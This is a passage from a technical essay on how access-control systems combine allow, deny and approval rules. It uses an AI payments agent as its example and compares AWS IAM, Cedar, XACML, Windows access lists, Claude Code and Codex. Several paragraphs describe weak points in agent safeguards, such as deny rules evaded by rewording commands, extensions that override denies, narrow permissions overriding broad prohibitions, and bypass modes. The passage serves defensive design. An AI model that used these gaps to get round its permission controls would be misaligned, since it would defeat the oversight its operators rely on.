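Adding a deny rule can never widen access. If *R* already contains an allow, the new rule changes the decision to "deny" or leaves it there; otherwise, the decision was already "deny". Adding an approval rule cannot widen access either, because it can turn an "allow" into a hold but cannot turn a "deny" into one. A security team can therefore add restrictions without reading every grant in the company.

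This guarantee covers only added rules. Editing an existing rule can widen access, as would raising the seven-day rule's exemption for small payments from €10 to €1,000. The guarantee also requires that, when missing facts prevent the gateway from evaluating a rule, it treats a deny rule as a denial and ignores a grant. It should treat an approval rule as a hold. For example, if the company requires approval for the first payment to any supplier and the gateway cannot reach the payment history, it can ask Dana, whose approval satisfies the rule whatever the history contains.

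The words "and deny otherwise" make denial the default. This default deny cannot be an ordinary member of *R*, because a deny that was always present would block every request. AWS's *Evaluation logic* ranks it last, so an allow overrides it, and an explicit deny overrides any allow.

A designer might therefore give default deny a rank of 0, include it in every request and take the maximum. This works if the only other answers are allow and deny, but it fails when there are approval rules. For the €12,000 payment, no grant applies but the €5,000 approval rule does, so *R* is {0, 2} and the maximum, 2, is a hold. Dana's "yes" would then have to either release the payment or leave it without permission. A company that treats approval as a condition has to test separately for a grant, as the formula does.

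AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that its engineers used automated reasoning to prove three properties of Cedar's decision procedure: it denies by default, a forbid overrides any permit, and the order of policies does not affect the decision. The proofs are strong evidence about how the engine combines policy results, but they cannot show that a company wrote the right rules.

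### How existing systems combine rules

Most systems in the table give priority to a deny, but they differ in what they do when no rule applies and in whether they have approval rules.

| System | A permit and a deny both apply | No rule applies | Approval | Does rule order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM | Deny | Deny, except for the account's root user | No separate answer | No |
| Cedar | Deny | Deny | No separate answer | No |
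| XACML, deny-overrides | Deny | Not applicable | No separate answer | No |
| XACML, deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | No separate answer | No |
| Windows access lists | The earlier entry decides | Deny | No separate answer | Yes |
| Claude Code | Deny | Depends on the permission mode | Ask beats allow | No, except for patterns that carve out exceptions |
| OpenAI Codex | Forbidden | No automatic permission to run outside the sandbox | Prompt beats allow | No |

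IAM is the service that controls access to AWS's cloud. An explicit deny in any applicable policy overrides any permission, but a missing permission does not always block access. An administrator can set a permissions boundary to cap what a user may do. According to AWS (2025), a policy attached to a resource in the same account can still grant access directly to that user, even when the boundary omits that permission. If the company needs to be sure that a user cannot delete the invoice archive, it should write an explicit deny.

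Despite its name, XACML's deny-unless-permit returns "permit" if any rule permits the request, even if ten others deny it. *Combining algorithms*, documentation from Axiomatics, which sells an XACML engine, says the algorithm is for cases in which a permit should have priority. Its advantage is that it always returns "permit" or "deny", never "not applicable" or "indeterminate". But if it combined Dana's grant with the seven-day rule, the seven-day rule would have no effect.

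Deny-unless-permit is useful as an outer wrapper. The company can combine its grants and prohibitions with deny-overrides, then put the combined policy inside deny-unless-permit. A "permit" stays a "permit", and every other result becomes "deny". The opposite algorithm, permit-unless-deny, would be a bad wrapper for payments because it turns every unclear result into a "permit".

Windows reads an access list from top to bottom. Microsoft's *Security Descriptor* gives the usual order as explicit deny, explicit allow, inherited deny, inherited allow. Explicit entries are attached to the file itself, and inherited entries come from the folders above it. If a folder denies agents access to payment files but one file inside it explicitly allows the second agent to write, the agent can write to that file because Windows reads the explicit allow before the inherited deny.

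The order also matters in lists that depart from this convention. Microsoft (2007) describes a list in which Alice can get write access because the entry granting it comes before one that denies her access. She cannot read, because the first entry does not grant read access and the later one denies it. In general, a user gets access if the entries grant everything she asked for before any entry denies part of it. Graphical editors often do not show the order, so an administrator could look at the right entries and still predict the wrong result.

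### Approval rules in coding agents

Claude Code and Codex can ask for approval instead of allowing or denying an action outright. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. Anthropic notes that a rule denying all commands for Amazon's cloud therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that an allow rule names. A company can also add a script, called a hook, to check each action. A hook can block an action, but if it returns "allow", the deny and ask rules still apply.

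OpenAI's *Rules* describes the same ranking for Codex, under the names forbidden, prompt and allow. Codex blocks a forbidden command without asking the user. When a command has several parts, Codex evaluates each part and applies the strictest result. Allowing "git add", which stages files, therefore doesn't allow an agent to combine it with a command that deletes everything on the disk. But Codex splits only simple scripts and treats more complicated ones as a single command. OpenAI labels these rules experimental.

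Unlike Claude Code, an agent tool that Docker documents checks deny rules, then allow, then ask, so it allows a request that matches both an allow and an ask rule without asking anyone. Suppose Dana's company wrote "allow payments up to €10,000" and "ask about payments above €5,000". The €8,000 payment would wait for Dana under Claude Code's ordering but go out without her approval under Docker's. A company that moves its rules from one product to another should test a request that matches both kinds of rule.

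Ranking the rules correctly helps only when the deny rule matches the action. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning "git push" does not match the same operation written as "git -C . push". For restrictions that must hold however the agent writes a command, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what programs can access.

Some parts of Claude Code follow different rules. An installed extension, called a mod, can approve an action that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has centrally managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Even with those protections, an organisation can change the default. The University of Vermont tells its users that in the sandbox's file settings, permission to read overrides a prohibition on reading, so users can widen their access. A centrally managed deny in the ordinary permission rules cannot be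 overridden, so an administrator who knew one of these settings might easily misjudge the other.

### When a more specific, later or higher-ranking rule might win

If every deny wins, nobody can write an exception just by adding a permission. Three other principles are meant to solve this problem.

One way to resolve conflicts between rules is to let the more specific rule win. People often think this way, with a general prohibition and a few exceptions. But it is often unclear which rule is more specific. "Allow any payment to Belmont" and "deny any payment above €5,000" overlap, but each also covers payments that the other doesn't. The principle also lets anyone who can write a narrow permission, including an agent that can edit its own settings, override a broad safeguard.

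Writing the exception into the prohibition is safer, as in "forbid payments to recently changed accounts unless the treasury has verified the new details". The person responsible for the safeguard then controls its exceptions. Claude Code similarly limits exceptions in its file rules. A pattern that begins with an exclamation mark can exempt some files from an earlier deny only if both rules are in the same source, so a project's settings cannot cancel a deny that the company manages centrally.

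If the latest decision always wins, a prohibition cannot survive a new grant, as Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues note in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. Suppose security staff forbid payments to Castor at 10:00, and at 11:00 Dana issues her usual grant for all approved suppliers. Her grant cancels the prohibition, although she may not have known about it. Time is a good guide to precedence only between versions of the same rule, where the author means the new text to replace the old.

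The most persuasive alternative to having denials always win is that the rule set by the higher authority takes precedence. If a finance director forbids the second agent to make payments, a grant from the payments agent should not override her. On this view, a junior employee's prohibition should not block the director's grant either. When denials always win, a junior employee or a compromised agent that can write deny rules can stop the company's payments.

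In a delegation chain, however, it can be hard to tell whose decision takes precedence. Suppose the director authorises Dana and a colleague, both authorise the payments agent, and that agent authorises a second agent. Dana and the colleague then each forbid the second agent to pay. Under the definition in the 2001 classification, Dana's prohibition does not cancel the payments agent's grant, because the payments agent also has authority through the colleague. The colleague's prohibition fails in the same way, because the payments agent also has authority through Dana. The second agent can therefore still pay, even though all its authority comes through Dana or the colleague, who have both forbidden it to pay.

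Cramer and colleagues call this a security threat and use a definition that avoids it. They prove that deciding who has access under that definition is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the system.

Companies can avoid the difficulty by keeping delegation simple. Limiting chains to *m* links keeps the work for a system of size *n* from growing faster than *n*ᵐ, which is about a million steps for 100 agents and three links. If everyone gets authority from only one source, so that the delegations form a tree, the work grows with the square of the system's size.

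A simpler solution for Dana's company is to use rank only to decide who may write, change or remove a rule, and to have deny take precedence whenever the gateway evaluates a request. The director can remove a junior employee's mistaken prohibition, but the gateway applies it until she does. Claude Code combines its settings in much the same way. Nobody can override a central deny from a lower level, and a user's deny also blocks a project's allow.

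### Emergency exceptions

A company occasionally has good reason to break one of its own prohibitions. For example, Belmont might have changed banks two days ago and now be threatening to stop deliveries this evening.

Cramer and colleagues list several conflict policies, one of which divides authorisations into strong and weak. A strong authorisation always overrides a weak one, and two strong ones are not allowed to conflict. An emergency exception can work the same way without changing how the gateway combines rules. The seven-day rule would forbid a payment "unless a valid emergency exception names it". Other prohibitions, such as a legal ban on paying a particular company, would have no such clause.

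The exception needs approval from someone other than Dana, because she wants the invoice paid. The company might choose its treasurer, who has authority over payment safeguards. OASIS's draft standard also recognises that a valuable transaction may need approval from several people acting in different capacities. The exception lifts only the seven-day rule, so the gateway still checks the credential and the grant, and Dana still has to approve the €8,000 payment.

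An exception needs a narrow scope and a time limit. The treasurer could authorise one payment of €8,000, for one invoice and one account number, until 18:00. A separate record should identify the treasurer, give the reason and the evidence, and show whether anybody used the exception. Someone other than the treasurer should review it the next day. If the company grants several exceptions a week, it should probably rewrite the rule.

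The main danger is that fraudsters invent emergencies. The seven-day rule exists to prevent the kind of fraud in which a caller claims that Belmont will stop deliveries unless the money arrives tonight. An urgent request therefore still needs evidence, though the company should look for it quickly. The treasurer should require someone to call Belmont on a number the company already had and confirm the new account. An agent may gather documents for the request but should have no power to grant the exception.

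A permanent bypass is much riskier than an exception limited to one action or one hour. AWS, for example, exempts an account's root user from default deny and gives it full access. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments, and administrators can disable it centrally. If a company keeps a powerful login for outages, it should store the login where agents can't reach it and alert staff whenever someone uses it.

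### Five versions of the €8,000 payment

The second agent asks to pay Belmont's €8,000 invoice at 15:10. Except for the fact in the left-hand column, everything is in order: Dana's grant covers the payment, the chain is valid and the account has not changed for a year.

| Version | What the gateway does | Is Dana asked? | A mistake that could release the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything verified | Holds the payment, checks again after approval, then pays | Yes | Letting an allow rule cancel the approval rule |
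| Account changed two days ago | Refuses because a deny rule applies | No | Stopping at the first permission |
| Change date unavailable | Refuses because it cannot evaluate a deny rule | No | Skipping the rule |
| Grant revoked after approval | Refuses at the final check | Already asked | Relying on the earlier result |
| Token without an expiry | Refuses at the credential check | No | Reading the missing expiry as "never expires" |

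If all the checks pass, Dana gets one request for approval. If she approves at 15:20, the gateway repeats its checks and releases the order immediately. If she does not answer before the deadline, the gateway refuses the order.

If the account changed two days ago, the agent gets a definite refusal. It can apply again once seven days have passed, but today's grant will have expired by then, so Dana will have to issue another. If the invoice cannot wait, staff can ask the treasurer for an exception. The agent should not keep resubmitting the order.

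When the change date is unavailable, the gateway also refuses the payment, but the agent can retry once the supplier register responds, which may take only minutes. If the register then shows no recent change, the gateway holds the payment and asks Dana to approve it. Asking her during the outage would be premature, because her approval cannot supply the date.

In the fourth version, Dana approves the invoice at 15:20. Security staff then learn that someone stole the payments agent's key, and they withdraw the grant at 15:25. When the gateway is ready to send the order at 15:26, its final check finds no valid grant, so it refuses. A gateway that treated approval as a source of permission and checked it before revocation would pay, because it would accept Dana's approval in place of the missing grant. If Dana later issues a new grant to a repaired agent, she should approve the invoice again,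 because she first approved it before anyone knew about the theft.

The missing token expiry may be the easiest fault to repair. Dana's recorded grant lasts until 18:00, so the agent can request a token with a valid expiry from the identity service and resubmit the order. The gateway then holds the order for her approval.

A request can have several faults at once. If the token has no expiry and Belmont's account changed two days ago, the gateway first reports only the token problem. When the agent tries again with a new token, the seven-day rule applies. This takes one extra attempt, but the gateway reveals nothing about Belmont's account to an agent without a valid credential.
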